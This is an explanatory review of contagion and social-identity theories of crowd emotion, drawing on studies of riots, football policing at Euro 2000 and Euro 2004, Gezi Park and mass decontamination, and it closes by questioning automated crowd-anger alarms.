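# AI systems that model and steer collective emotion in crowds and online groups

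## Two accounts of how emotion spreads in a crowd

Some computer systems estimate how a crowd or an online group feels and then try to change that feeling. In Eindhoven, the Netherlands, researchers and the city fitted Stratumseind, a street of bars, with sensors and with lamps that could change colour and brightness. They hoped the right light would calm people before fights broke out. Other systems try to influence online groups by posting in a chat or changing which posts people see.

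Anyone who builds such a system has to assume something about how emotion spreads between people. In one account, anger spreads like a cold, so it makes sense to catch it early, thin out the crowd and keep angry people away from calm ones. In the other, people are angry because of what is happening to a group they belong to. Thinning out the crowd then doesn't remove the reason for their anger and may give them another. Psychologists have argued about these two accounts for over a century.

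A collective emotion is one that many members of a group feel at the same time and in response to one another. Two hundred commuters whose train has been cancelled may all be annoyed, but this is not a collective emotion, because each would be just as annoyed alone. Football supporters celebrating a goal are happy partly because the people around them are. A sensor or text classifier that averages the mood of two hundred people could return the same number in both cases.

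The German philosopher Max Scheler worked on this distinction in 1913. In his best-known example, two parents grieving over their dead child share a single feeling. A friend who sees their grief and pities them has a different kind of feeling, one about theirs. Scheler set both apart from a mood that someone picks up without grasping where it came from. That boundary is hard to maintain, as Thonhauser (2022) points out in *A critique of the crowd psychological heritage in early sociology*, using an example from Scheler's own work. In 1916 Scheler described German enthusiasm for the First World War as a truly shared feeling, but by 1923 he had reclassified it as infection. Thonhauser suspects that people often call an emotion contagious when they mean that nobody had good reason to feel it.

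Members of a crowd can also overestimate how alike they are. In *The Psychology of Crowd Behaviour*, the social psychologist John Drury (2025) describes interviews that Vestergren and colleagues held in the queue for Queen Elizabeth's lying-in-state in 2022. Some people had come because they were grieving, others to honour a relative or just to be part of history, but they believed that everyone else was there to pay respect to the monarch.

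### Le Bon and the image of disease

The older account goes back to *Psychologie des Foules* (1895), translated as *The Crowd*, by the French writer Gustave Le Bon. He argued that when people form a crowd, in his special sense of the word, their conscious personalities vanish and a collective mind takes over, in which sentiment overrides reason. Each member becomes as open to suggestion as someone under hypnosis, and feelings and ideas pass from one to the next by contagion. He counted juries and parliaments as crowds, as well as mobs.

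Le Bon meant the comparison with disease seriously. People with flu can name a cause for it but can't give a reason. They don't notice the moment they catch it and can't prevent it by willpower; at most, they can avoid crowded rooms. Thonhauser calls this the disease model of emotion transfer. If the model is applied to an angry crowd, there is no point in asking what the anger is about, which is convenient for whoever the crowd is angry with.

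That consequence suited Le Bon's politics. Thonhauser shows that *The Crowd* was the middle volume of a trilogy directed against other "races", the lower classes and socialism, and that Le Bon relied far more on imagery than on argument. The idea that emotions spread by contagion therefore began with very little evidence, though that doesn't make it false. Even so, Max Weber, one of the founders of German sociology, accepted Le Bon's description of crowds and left the subject to crowd psychology. In *Contemporary understanding of riots*, Stott and Drury find the same ideas in popular explanations of the English riots of 2011.

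In the 1990s the psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson proposed a much more careful, scientific account of emotional contagion. In its primitive form, they argued, contagion takes two steps. People automatically copy the faces, voices and postures around them, and feedback from their own muscles and voice then shifts what they feel toward the emotion they copied. This account keeps Le Bon's claim that the process is largely automatic, unconscious and beyond control, and that exposure to another person is enough to start it, but it doesn't require a collective mind or imply that crowds are barbaric.

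### Losing oneself in the group

Le Bon also thought that people lose their sense of self in a crowd, and this idea became the theory of deindividuation. Its advocates held that people who no longer feel distinct from those around them drop their inner restraints and break social norms they would otherwise keep. *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiments that established the theory. In 1952 Leon Festinger and two colleagues had groups of Michigan students read a made-up claim that most people deeply resent at least one parent, then discuss their feelings towards their own parents. Afterwards the students tried to recall who had said what, and those in groups that expressed more hostility made more mistakes. Festinger took this as a sign that restraint falls as people merge into a group, though the correlation doesn't show which came first.

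In Philip Zimbardo's 1969 experiment, some groups of four sat in a badly lit room in lab coats and masks, and nobody used their names. Other groups wore large name tags. All of them then had to give electric shocks to a stranger they could see through a one-way mirror. The shocks were fake and the stranger screamed on cue, but the participants didn't know this. The masked participants gave longer shocks. Only the participants with name tags were influenced by whether the stranger had earlier come across as a kindly volunteer or as a selfish man who disliked Jews.

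*Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998) pooled 60 independent studies of this kind, most of which had varied participants' anonymity, self-awareness or group size. If the theory were right, "deindividuated" participants should have broken general social norms more often and shown signs of a distinct mental state in which they had lost themselves. Postmes and Spears found little support for either prediction. People in these conditions instead conformed more to the norms of the particular situation. This suggests a different reading of Zimbardo's result, because when an experimenter asks a masked participant to give shocks, giving shocks is the expected thing to do.

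A study of trick-or-treating children, which PsyPost summarises, partly supports both accounts. The first child to reach the table was more likely to steal sweets or money if anonymous or in a group, much as Zimbardo would have expected. Most of the others then did the same as the first child, whether that meant stealing or taking nothing extra.

Postmes and Spears had a stake in the outcome, since they were developing a rival theory. *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* (2013), by Spears and Postmes, describes the experiments that support that theory. In 1984, the psychologist Stephen Reicher dressed science and social science students in overalls and hoods, the classic way of producing deindividuation. The hooded students followed the norms of their own group more closely than students in ordinary clothes. In 1990, Spears and colleagues had psychology students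 discuss various topics after telling them what psychology students typically thought. Some sat face to face and others alone in separate rooms. The isolated, anonymous students moved furthest towards the group's view when the researchers had stressed that they were taking part as psychology students, but moved away from it when the researchers had stressed individual personality. This implies that an anonymous member of an online group, alone at a screen, may be more influenced by the group than someone sitting in the room with it.

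### From personal to group identity

The rival theory holds that everyone has several social identities besides a personal one. A social identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group, together with that group's norms. The same woman may be a nurse, a Catholic and a Bristol City supporter, and which of these guides her depends on where she is. On this view, people in a crowd keep their sense of self but shift from their personal identity to one they share with others present, and they follow that group's norms.

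Reicher's study of the 1980 St Pauls riot in Bristol is the founding case, and Drury calls it perhaps the most influential study of crowd behaviour in psychology. Early in the riot somebody threw stones at the police, and others quickly joined in. When somebody threw a stone at a bus, people in the crowd criticised it and nobody followed. Both acts happened in plain view of excited people standing close together, so exposure alone can't explain why only the first spread. Reicher argues that in a new situation people learn what their group does by watching fellow members, but copy only actions that fit what they believe the group to be. On this account, the attack on the bus didn't spread because, unlike fighting the police, it didn't fit the crowd's idea of who they were.

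Reicher later organised the theory into three "transformations", which Drury uses to frame two decades of research.

The *cognitive* transformation is the shift in how people see themselves. They take on the group's values and count its success as their own, even when this requires some personal sacrifice. The shift can also change how they experience their surroundings. At the Magh Mela, a Hindu festival in northern India where millions camp in the cold amid constant loud noise, pilgrims judged the cold and the noise more positively the more they saw them as part of being a pilgrim.

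The *relational* transformation happens between people. I have to regard myself as a member and also believe that the people around me are members and see me as one. Strangers then begin to trust each other, expect help, stand closer and coordinate without instructions. Alnabulsi and Drury surveyed pilgrims at the Grand Mosque in Mecca, one of the most crowded places on the Hajj, and found that a shared identity reduced the feeling of danger that comes with density. Pilgrims felt safe because they thought others would help them. Drury warns that people can feel safer in such a crowd than they are.

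The *affective* transformation follows from the other two. People who can count on those around them can do things they ordinarily can't, such as performing a sacred rite together or standing up to the police, and doing them feels exhilarating. Seeing that everyone else shares a feeling also confirms and strengthens it. This applies as much to anger, hatred, fear and grief as to joy.

In this account, emotion therefore comes last in the sequence, whereas Le Bon put it first. Using light, music or soothing messages to change only the emotion leaves in place the identity and relationships that produced it.

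Drury uses "psychological crowd" for people in one place who see themselves as members of the same group. Le Bon used the same phrase for almost the opposite idea, a gathering in which individual minds have dissolved. People who merely share a space are a physical crowd. A railway concourse at rush hour may hold no psychological crowd, while a derby match holds two, one for each team's supporters. You can't tell from a camera's head count how many groups the people belong to.

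Emergency planning shows that officials who assume fear is contagious can cause some of the emotion they fear. After a chemical or radiological attack, responders have to get large numbers of people to undress and shower. Carter and colleagues found that official guidance expected the public to panic, and that responders who acted on this by withholding information, shouting and making threats got anxiety, anger and refusals. In later field experiments, responders explained what they were doing and gave practical help. The public came to see them as being on the same side, and decontamination took closer to the ideal time.

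### Testing who copies whom

The two accounts make different predictions. If emotion spreads by contagion, anyone close enough to see or hear it should catch it, whoever it comes from, and more exposure should mean more spread. If the spread depends on group identity, people should pick up feelings and actions mainly from fellow members, and only those that suit the group, and seeing opponents celebrate should make them gloomy.

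*Self-categorization as a basis of behavioural mimicry* (Neville, Drury and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the cleaner tests, which took place in a gallery of the Science Museum in London. Visitors sat in small groups round a large display, and each moved a dot on it with a phone or tablet. The researchers assigned them at random to a red or a blue group, but told them that a personality quiz or their taste in paintings had placed them with similar people. Extra dots then appeared, half red and half blue. Participants took these for other players, but the researchers had programmed their movements in advance. Nobody knew whose dot was whose, so neither friendship nor a wish to impress a neighbour could explain any copying. The analysis covered 965 people.

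In one task, players steered through a maze to a target on the left or the right, while the programmed red dots went one way and the programmed blue dots went the other. About 57% of red players and 58% of blue players went the same way as the dots of their own colour, where 50% would mean no influence. In a second task, players waited in a circle for ten seconds at a time while the programmed red dots fidgeted and the blue ones kept still. Red players moved about 10% further than blue players. In a third task, players answered questions of taste, such as whether they would rather be able to fly or be invisible, and the colour of the other dots made no difference to their answers.

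Belonging to a group invented ten minutes earlier, on false grounds, was enough to change whom people copied, even when the behaviour was fidgeting. That is hard to reconcile with automatic copying of whoever is nearby. The effect is modest, though, and the design has gaps. Every player saw both colours at once, so the experiment can show only that the other group's dots had less influence, not that they had none. The red dots were always the ones that fidgeted. The researchers had also predicted an effect in the task about tastes, but found none. Their explanation, that a personal preference has nothing to do with the group, is reasonable but came after the fact. The experiment also tested only the copying of movement, which is the first step in Hatfield's model, and not the spread of emotion.

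Other experiments study emotion itself. *Right Temporoparietal Junction Modulates In-Group Bias in Facial Emotional Mimicry* (2020) cites several in which people copied the emotional expressions of their own group more than those of outsiders. Some used electrodes on the face to detect movements too small to see. The review *The role of self-representation in emotional contagion* (2024) describes a study in which one person watched an emotional video and then spent time with another person. Happiness spread between friends but not between strangers. This result counts against spread by mere exposure, but it doesn't specifically support social identity, because friendship isn't the same as group membership. Neville and colleagues themselves note that people sometimes copy outsiders *more*, apparently to appease them, which complicates the identity account.

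Riots that spread from town to town are a larger-scale test of the two accounts. Most people who hear about a riot elsewhere don't start one, which is hard to explain if emotion spreads through exposure. Drury and his colleagues studied how rioting spread and found that people who took to the streets were often acting on a meta-perception, psychologists' term for a belief about what other people think, feel or intend. They knew their neighbours resented the police, heard that people nearby were fighting the police, and concluded that their neighbours would be out that night. The news from the other town influenced them mostly by shaping what they expected their neighbours to do.

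### What remains of contagion

Mimicry itself is well established, and some of the evidence for emotional contagion is good. In *Evidence for Unintentional Emotional Contagion Beyond Dyads* (2013), Dezecache, Conty and colleagues tested whether an emotion could pass along a chain of people, as it would have to do to cross a crowd. A woman watched six-second clips of landscapes or of actors showing joy or fear. In the next booth, behind a screen, a man watched her face by webcam. The researchers had told her that the other person in the room was taking part in a different experiment and that the webcam was only there to check that she paid attention, so she didn't know he was watching and had no reason to signal anything to him. Electrodes measured activity in the muscle that pulls his mouth into a smile and the one that draws his brows together.

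The man's smiling muscle became more active when the woman watched clips of joy, and his frowning muscle when she watched clips of fear. The differences from the landscape clips were moderate (standardised effects of 0.45 and 0.68), and his skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose slightly with both emotions. Dezecache and colleagues report that the effect held even when nobody could explicitly recognise an emotion in the woman's face. The participants were strangers, and no one had told them they belonged to the same group.

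This is evidence that a trace of feeling can pass through someone who isn't trying to send it, but the study was small. Thirty men took the watching role, and excluding noisy recordings left between 17 and 23 of them for each measure. A twitch of the cheek doesn't establish that the men felt an emotion, and it shows even less about how a riot starts. After each clip, the men also had to write down what they thought the woman had just seen, so they were reading her face for information from the start. Dezecache and colleagues say that their design can't separate copying from interpretation.

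Another explanation, called social appraisal, is that people use the reactions of others as information about what a situation means, and then feel accordingly. If everyone on a platform suddenly looks frightened, fear is a sensible response, because they have probably seen a threat. From the outside this looks just like contagion. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the right response to an emotion is a different one. Someone facing an angry stranger is more likely to become afraid than angry, which is hard to explain if people copy an expression first and feel the emotion second. Thonhauser also cites experimental findings that people seem to interpret an expression before they mimic it.

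Social appraisal, rather than contagion, explains why alarm can spread through a crowd of strangers who share no identity. Drury describes an incident in which hundreds of people thought they were under terrorist attack. People in emergencies more often ignore signs of danger than overreact to them, and this pattern seems to reverse only after recent, genuine threats. People who have just lived through real attacks have reason to treat a stranger's running as a warning. Behaviour during the incident also varied widely. Some people pushed and competed while others helped, and there was little common understanding of what the threat was.

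Group membership then affects the appraisal, because people treat some sources as better informed about their own situation than others. A fan who sees a fellow supporter furious at a referee concludes that their team has been wronged, but draws the opposite conclusion from a rival's fury. The evidence suggests that quick, low-level copying occurs, even between strangers, that much of what looks like copying is people drawing conclusions from each other's reactions, and that both grow stronger or weaker with the relationship. Very little of it suggests that exposure alone can spread a full emotion, such as rage, through a large crowd.

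### Objections to the identity account

Critics most often object that the evidence from real crowds relies heavily on what people told researchers afterwards. Someone who threw stones in a riot has good reason to describe it later as a considered act. Survivors of the 2005 London Underground bombings shared water and gave first aid, and they told interviewers that strangers in the wrecked carriages had come to feel united. But they may have remembered feeling more united than they did at the time.

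Proponents have several replies. One is to check accounts against other records. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* (Stott, Ball and colleagues, 2023) does this for the 2011 rioting in the London borough of Haringey by combining multiple sources of data. Another is to create the identity first and then observe how people behave. In field experiments by Templeton and colleagues, people walking in a crowd stayed closer together and moved more slowly when the researchers had made a common identity salient. In a virtual reality evacuation, participants with low social identity were more likely to push others out of the way.

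Surveys at events are weaker evidence than they might seem. Novelli, Drury and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdedness Mediates the Effect of Social Identification on Positive Emotion*, found that people at an outdoor concert who identified with the crowd felt less crowded and, as a result, happier. But the finding rests on questionnaires from 48 people, and happy people may be more willing to say that they belong.

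The best evidence on cause and effect comes from Pakistan, where a lottery for places on the Hajj allowed Clingingsmith and colleagues to compare applicants who went with those who didn't. Taking part in this vast crowd made people more inclined to believe in equality and harmony among ethnic groups. Clingingsmith and colleagues couldn't establish whether shared identity was the reason, and neither their study nor the experiments above tracked an emotion as it spread from one person to the next in a live crowd.

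A harder objection is that the theory can explain any outcome, because researchers can infer whether an action fitted the group's identity from whether it spread. Unless they establish the group's norms beforehand, no result could count against the theory. The experiments with Reicher's hooded students and the psychology students at their terminals partly answer this objection, because the experimenters knew the norm in advance and predicted who would follow it. The St Pauls case doesn't answer it, and the failed prediction in the Science Museum shows how tempting it is to decide afterwards what fitted the group's identity.

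Drury, Reicher, Stott and a fairly small circle of colleagues built the theory, ran many of the studies that support it and wrote the reviews. Researchers outside this circle have since reported crowd conflict in Hong Kong, Chile and North America that follows the pattern the theory describes. Outside findings on anonymous groups are more mixed. Vilanova and colleagues point to 2015 work by Walther and others that produced the result Spears and Postmes would predict, but through a different mechanism from the one they propose.

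## Football and protest policing: when force escalates conflict

Violent crowds usually have an opponent, as the one in St Pauls did, and it is often the police. A theory that covers only the crowd therefore leaves out half of the encounter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Reicher, Drury and Stott extended their account to cover both sides and called it the elaborated social identity model (ESIM). According to the model, a riot can grow out of a series of reactions between two groups, even if neither set out to start one.

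Drury gives two conditions for escalation. The police and the crowd have to disagree about what the crowd is entitled to do. Marchers may believe they are exercising a traditional right, for example, while officers see a threat to public order. The police also have to be strong enough to impose their view, perhaps by clearing the street. If they then use force that the crowd sees as unfair, hitting back starts to look justified, even to people who would normally disapprove. If the police use force against everyone, they also unite people who had little in common, such as students, pensioners and anarchists, because all of them have been charged at. People feel that everyone around them agrees, so they expect support if they resist, which gives them the confidence to do it. The police see a crowd fighting them, conclude that it was as dangerous as they had feared, and use more force.

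The force has to seem both unfair and indiscriminate to have its full effect. If officers arrest a man who has just thrown a bottle, bystanders may think he deserved it. If they arrest the wrong man, his friends will be furious, but the rest of the crowd has no particular reason to join in.

*Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier analysis of the 1990 London poll tax riot that follows this sequence. Most demonstrators thought of themselves as peaceful and kept their distance from the few who wanted to fight. After some protesters sat down on the route, the police treated the whole march as a threat and used force against it fairly indiscriminately. Demonstrators then began to see the people fighting the police as typical members of their own group.

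Drury stresses that the two conditions are rare and that most protests take place without conflict. The model describes how trouble spreads once a confrontation has begun, and it doesn't imply that every police line causes a riot.

### Euro 2000 and Euro 2004

The best-known test came from football, at the 2000 European Championship in Belgium and the Netherlands. Newspapers expected England's supporters to cause serious disorder in both countries. Pearson and Stott (2022) describe what happened in two of the host cities in *A New Agenda for Football Crowd Management*.

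More than 15,000 England fans went to Eindhoven, the city that later put calming lamps on Stratumseind. The police knew of over 100 hooligans among them. Officers in ordinary uniform walked around in pairs and talked to people, while riot police waited out of sight. There was no disorder, and the police made only a handful of arrests. A few days later, in Charleroi in Belgium, riot police stood in squads apart from the fans, and two water cannon were parked in full view before any trouble began. When a fight broke out and people threw some plastic chairs, the police drove a cannon into the square and sprayed the entire crowd. Pearson and Stott write that television footage shows far more missiles after the first burst of water than before it. Belgium arrested and deported over 965 England fans during the tournament, only one of whom faced a criminal charge, while the Netherlands deported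 six.

In *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at “Euro 2000”*, Stott (2003) surveyed Belgian gendarmes and found that their view of England fans was consistent with using force against them fairly indiscriminately. A questionnaire can't show that these beliefs caused what officers did in Charleroi. Comparison with Eindhoven is also complicated by the opponents, since England played Germany, an old rival, in Charleroi and Portugal in Eindhoven.

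Over the next few years Stott and Otto Adang, a researcher at the Dutch police academy, observed 34 matches involving English fans in nine countries and used what they learned to advise police. Portugal, which hosted the 2004 championship, has two main police forces. The Polícia de Segurança Pública (PSP), which covers the big cities, based its plans on the advice. The Guarda Nacional Republicana (GNR), which covers small towns and the countryside, did not follow it, preferring a more visible and reactive style. Its territory included Albufeira, a resort in the Algarve where thousands of fans were staying.

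The PSP planned its response in four levels. Officers in ordinary uniform and baseball caps went out first, to help fans and watch for trouble. If they couldn't settle a problem, larger squads in ordinary uniform arrived, carrying helmets, and tried talking and some pushing. If that failed, they put on the helmets and drew their batons. Riot police with shields and water cannon were the last level, and stayed hidden unless needed.

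To see whether the plan worked, researchers attended 14 matches and took 1,896 structured samples of what fans and police were doing. Uniformed officers were visible in just over half of the samples, usually in small numbers. Less than 1% of the samples included disorder, compared with 10% in a similar study of Euro 2000. In *Tackling football hooliganism*, Stott, Adang and colleagues (2008) combined these observations with a survey of England fans and concluded that the style of policing explained the calm "in large part".

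### Lisbon and Albufeira

The researchers also followed England's supporters from place to place, and their field notes illustrate the policing model better than the percentages do. On the night before England's first match, about 400 or 500 fans, many of them drunk, spilled onto the road around Rossio Square in Lisbon. About 15 officers formed a line and eased them back. When the police detained a few people, others began to throw things, and a squad in protective equipment arrived, so "low profile" policing could still include visible riot gear. Between 15 and 30 fans then advanced on the police. Another England fan ran in front of them and shouted, "We're English, where's your pride?" The group stopped, other fans told everyone to calm down, and the police reduced their numbers.

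Nine days later about 75 Croatian fans walked into the square, some with covered faces, and began collecting bottles. An England fan who described himself and his friends as hooligans went to the police and asked them to deal with it. He told a researcher that the others would all join in if a fight started, and that they would get the blame. The Croatians dispersed soon afterwards.

After a pickpocket stabbed an England fan to death in Lisbon, other fans hung up a flag promising revenge. The third incident began when a Portugal supporter tried to take it down. Around ten England fans attacked him, and a large group of Portugal fans chased them into a café. About thirty officers surrounded the café with their batons sheathed, held the Portugal fans back and then drove the England fans away in unmarked cars. Elsewhere in the square, the two sets of supporters went on celebrating together.

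Albufeira had riots on two consecutive nights. On the first, according to a doorman, the police ordered a bar to close, which pushed its customers onto a road where cars were still passing. People later attacked a small group of officers, and the GNR then fought a crowd of up to 400. On the second night, some fans attacked four men who were filming them, and about 20 then attacked a bar with chairs and tables. The police charged at the attackers and kept going, hitting one England fan with a baton just after he had called the attackers idiots for starting it. When somebody threw a plastic chair, the police charged the whole crowd. Things calmed down, but at 2:55 a.m. about 20 officers in protective equipment began hitting people standing at a road junction, and fans who had been walking away turned round to throw things.

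Fans began the violence on that second night, but on this account the GNR spread it to people who had been against it. Many England fans went on criticising the troublemakers, but unlike the man in Lisbon, none of them tried to stop anyone. Stott and colleagues suggest that peaceful fans no longer felt able to intervene once the police were hitting everybody.

This story is persuasive, but policing wasn't the only difference between the two places. Lisbon's square filled up around matches in the afternoon and evening, while Albufeira's trouble came after midnight on a street of bars. The structured samples covered only the tournament venues, so the figure of less than 1% excludes Albufeira's riots. The evidence on Albufeira comes mostly from field notes, video and interviews, and the researchers were present only on the second night. They had also advised the PSP, so they were in effect evaluating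 their own work. As a precaution, they required at least two independent sources to agree on their account of events unless they said otherwise, although many of the most telling details come from their own notes.

Another explanation is that Britain had stopped hooligans from travelling, since banning orders kept more than 2,500 people at home. Pearson and Stott reply that self-declared hooligans were present in both Lisbon and Albufeira, so their absence can't explain why only Albufeira had riots. This is a good answer to why the two places differed, but a weaker one to why Portugal was calmer than Belgium four years earlier, because the bans could still have kept away some of the people most likely to start fights.

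### Gezi Park

Protests are a harder case for the model than football crowds, because fans already share an identity when they arrive, while protesters may dislike each other. In late May 2013, a few hundred people camped in Gezi Park in central Istanbul to save it from destruction. Police burned their tents at five in the morning, and protests followed in all but two of Turkey's cities.

*We are more than Alliances between Groups* (Uluğ and Acar, 2016) cites a survey of 4,411 people in the park during the first week of June. Almost 94% said they had come as ordinary citizens rather than for a party or organisation, and nearly half had never protested before. Police brutality was among the main reasons people gave for coming, which is a fairly direct sign that force had enlarged the crowd it was meant to disperse.

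Uluğ and Acar also interviewed 24 activists from ten groups, including feminists, anti-capitalist Muslims, Kurdish activists, Turkish nationalists and supporters of the football club Beşiktaş. The prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had called the protesters *çapulcu*, or looters, and they cheerfully adopted the word for themselves. It gave them a shared identity while they remained feminists or nationalists. Uluğ and Acar argue that differences between the groups faded when the police were visible or especially brutal, and returned when the police withdrew.

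Despite this unity, nationalists and Kurdish activists said they didn't feel close to each other, and one group of Turkish nationalists felt close to nobody in the park except the religious Muslims. The interviews also can't separate the effect of police force from that of Erdoğan's insult, which likewise treated everyone in the park as the same kind of person. The 24 interviewees were an odd sample of the crowd because they were committed activists, while hardly anyone in the park said they had come on behalf of an organisation.

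Drury describes a longer study, by Vestergren and colleagues, that shows such unity can last. They followed environmental campaigners for 18 months, during which the police evicted them by force. Local residents and activists had seen each other as very different sorts of people, but after the eviction they came to see themselves as one group. Some became more self-confident and changed what they bought. The changes lasted in people who stayed involved and faded in those who drifted away.

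### Does force cause the violence?

Police send riot squads where they expect trouble, so force and violence would tend to occur together even if force had no effect on violence. This problem of reverse causation affects nearly all the evidence from real crowds.

In Portugal, the PSP and the GNR chose their policing styles before the tournament, so the GNR's approach was not a response to violence in Albufeira. Which style fans met depended on which force policed the area. Scientific American called the tournament "a giant experiment", but that overstates it, because nobody assigned the two styles to comparable towns.

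The study of Euro 2000 is more informative because Adang and Cuvelier sorted their observations by how risky the authorities had judged each match beforehand. The worst disorder came at normal-risk matches in cities with high-profile policing. If heavy policing had merely followed danger, the worst disorder should have come at the riskier matches. At those matches, disorder was similar in cities with and without high-profile policing, although the high-profile cities had nearly three times as many visible police.

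Pearson and Stott conclude that high-profile policing was at best ineffective and at worst counterproductive. But in the same figures, low-profile policing had no measurable benefit at the matches where a benefit would matter most. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the risk ratings, which Pearson and Stott themselves argue were poor. If they are right, sorting matches by rating doesn't fully account for differences in risk.

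Adang had collected a larger set of observations in the 1980s, before he worked with Stott. *Initiation and Escalation of Collective Violence* reports on 60 football matches and 77 protests in the Netherlands, which he chose mainly because trouble seemed possible. He walked around listening to police radio and recorded 700 hours of observations on a cassette recorder in his jacket pocket. He noted what had happened in the two minutes before each outbreak of violence.

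Some of his results fit the ESIM well. More than half of the violence against police happened while they were stopping, moving or arresting people. Fan violence followed in 46% of cases when police stopped away fans on arrival at the railway station, and in none when they let them through. When police held away fans in the stadium after the match to prevent fights outside, there was violence in 45% of cases, against 5% when the fans could leave at once. Police may well have stopped the groups that already seemed likely to cause trouble, so these gaps probably exaggerate the effect. But the fans' behaviour wasn't the only influence on how much force police used, since it didn't explain why dog handlers used violence more often than mounted officers in comparable situations.

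Other results fit badly with the idea that police force escalates conflict. Adang could find no trigger for about half of the outbreaks. Police measures came just before 32% of the violent acts by protesters and only 11% of those by fans. Being near the police often seemed to restrain people. Protesters attacked 54% of unguarded likely targets, such as embassies and government buildings, but only 15% of guarded ones. Fans were more violent the further they were from the police, and when police reacted to an outbreak, the next one took longer on average to begin.

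Adang concludes that police action doesn't typically start collective violence, though coercion applied to a whole group often goes with escalation. He thinks much of the violence comes from young men who look for rivals to fight and take care not to get caught. The ESIM does little to explain them. The guarded buildings are consistent with the model, because an officer standing at a door isn't attacking anyone, but the model shouldn't be read as a case for keeping the police away. Adang also saw very little of the self-policing that is so important in the Lisbon account. People openly disapproved of violence by their own side in 9% of violent incidents at protests and 3% at football matches. His data come from one country almost forty years ago, and policing there has changed since, partly because of his work.

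### An experiment with showers

An experiment avoids the problem of reverse causation because the researcher decides how the authorities behave. Researchers can't randomly assign football crowds to be policed with force, but mass decontamination is similar in some ways, since a few people in uniform have to direct a large, anxious crowd that they can't force to comply. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a set of recommendations based on the social identity approach, warns that trying to coerce the public would make the operation seem less legitimate and so increase conflict. That prediction came from the research on football policing.

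Carter, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes in a Mass Decontamination*, tested part of it in a car park at the University of Sussex. They asked 111 students to imagine a chemical release in a lecture theatre. Firefighters in protective suits then took the students, in swimwear, through a real decontamination unit. Students in one session got regular updates, an explanation of why the shower mattered for their health, and full practical instructions. Those in a second session got the practical instructions without the explanation, as in current practice. Those in a third got only basic instructions.

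| | Explanation and instructions | Current practice | Basic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (target 9 min 30 s) | 10 min 48 s | 14 min 50 s | 11 min 50 s |
| Gap between fastest and slowest group | 1 min 30 s | 6 min 30 s | 11 min 18 s |
| How legitimate the responders seemed (average rating) | 6.41 | 5.01 | 4.85 |
| Identification with the responders (average rating) | 4.12 | 3.17 | 2.83 |

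Students who got only basic instructions disobeyed and hesitated most. One of their groups finished in eight and a half minutes, which probably means they didn't wash properly. The students rated legitimacy both before and after, and those in all three sessions expected fair treatment at the start. Ratings rose slightly among those who got explanations. Telling the others too little was enough to make their ratings fall sharply, although nobody had mistreated them.

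The experiment has several weaknesses. Carter and colleagues ran the sessions in a fixed order, with the full explanation last, so the firefighters may have improved with practice, though practice alone would not explain why the middle session was the slowest. The students chose their own time slots, but didn't know what each involved. The researchers couldn't test the timing differences for statistical significance because people went through in groups. Students' stated willingness to comply in a real emergency also didn't differ significantly between sessions. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident*, a set of guiding principles for planners, cites the experiment as evidence that good communication speeds up decontamination and could save lives, but timings from one morning are not enough to support that claim.

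The experiment also tested silence rather than force, since none of the firefighters shouted at or threatened the students. The evidence that shouting and threats backfire comes from Carter's studies of real incidents and interviews with responders. Reverse causation is again possible there, because responders may shout at a crowd that is already refusing to cooperate. The experiment supports one link in the ESIM, that how authorities treat people affects whether people see them as legitimate and on their side. The evidence for the later links, in which a crowd unites and fights back, is still observational.

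### Four alternatives and their critics

Police can use the ESIM to identify what to avoid, but not to decide what to do instead. So in 2004 Reicher, Stott, Adang and a police colleague proposed four principles.

*Education* means learning who is in the crowd and what they care about. In the Netherlands Police Academy's *How police can manage international soccer tournaments*, Adang describes French police growing nervous when Manchester United fans sang new words to the tune of the Marseillaise, which sounded like mockery. The song honoured Eric Cantona, the club's former French star. *Facilitation* means helping people do the lawful things they came for, as the PSP did by letting England fans take over Rossio Square. *Communication* means talking to people early and explaining any limits. Portuguese officers travelled to England before the tournament to meet supporters' groups. *Differentiation*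 means acting against the people causing a problem and leaving the rest alone. The officers with sheathed batons around the café did this. When footballs were flying around the square, other officers did the same by waiting until a ball came to them and locking it in their car.

None of this rules out force, and Pearson and Stott say that fans often accepted heavy policing when violence had already begun and the police targeted the people responsible. They advise police to keep reassessing the risk during an event rather than rely on a label such as "high-risk match" assigned weeks earlier. Police in Britain, Denmark, Sweden and Ohio have adopted innovations based on the model.

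Some police officers and some protesters dislike the approach. Drury reports two complaints from the protesters' side. One is that when police "facilitate" the protests they consider legitimate, they make it easier to crack down on the others, and the protests police accept are likely to be the least challenging. The other is that police use "dialogue" and "liaison" to gather intelligence on the people they talk to.

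The second complaint is hard to dismiss. An officer who wants to understand a crowd needs to know which groups are in it, who influences them and what they plan to do, and much the same information would go into an intelligence file. Adang openly recommends getting to know young men who look for confrontations, partly because it makes them less anonymous to the authorities. Police in the Dutch city of Arnhem combined a more tailored approach to fans with systematic information on individuals, and Adang counts it as a success that more of their arrests led to prosecution. That may be reasonable with people who arrange fights. Peaceful protesters have more to lose, and if they believe a friendly officer is recording what they say, they'll stop talking to him. The police would then lose warnings like the one the England fan in Lisbon gave them about the Croatians.

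### What this implies for an automated alarm

None of these researchers studied a computer system that detects an angry crowd and triggers a response, so applying the ESIM to one is an inference. If the model is broadly right, though, a system that gives a whole square a single anger score is flawed even before anyone responds to the score. It treats everyone in the square as the same, which was the mistake the police made in Charleroi and Albufeira.

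Anger is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The man who ran out in front of his fellow fans in Lisbon was preventing a fight, but he was shouting aggressively, so a system using microphones or cameras would probably have counted him among the angry fans. It would also have counted the fan who cursed the troublemakers in Albufeira. Adang's figures suggest how often an alarm triggered by anger might be wrong. Of 217 provocations he saw at football matches, such as insults and threats, only 16 led to violence by fans. Goals led to violence more often, 32 times out of 168.

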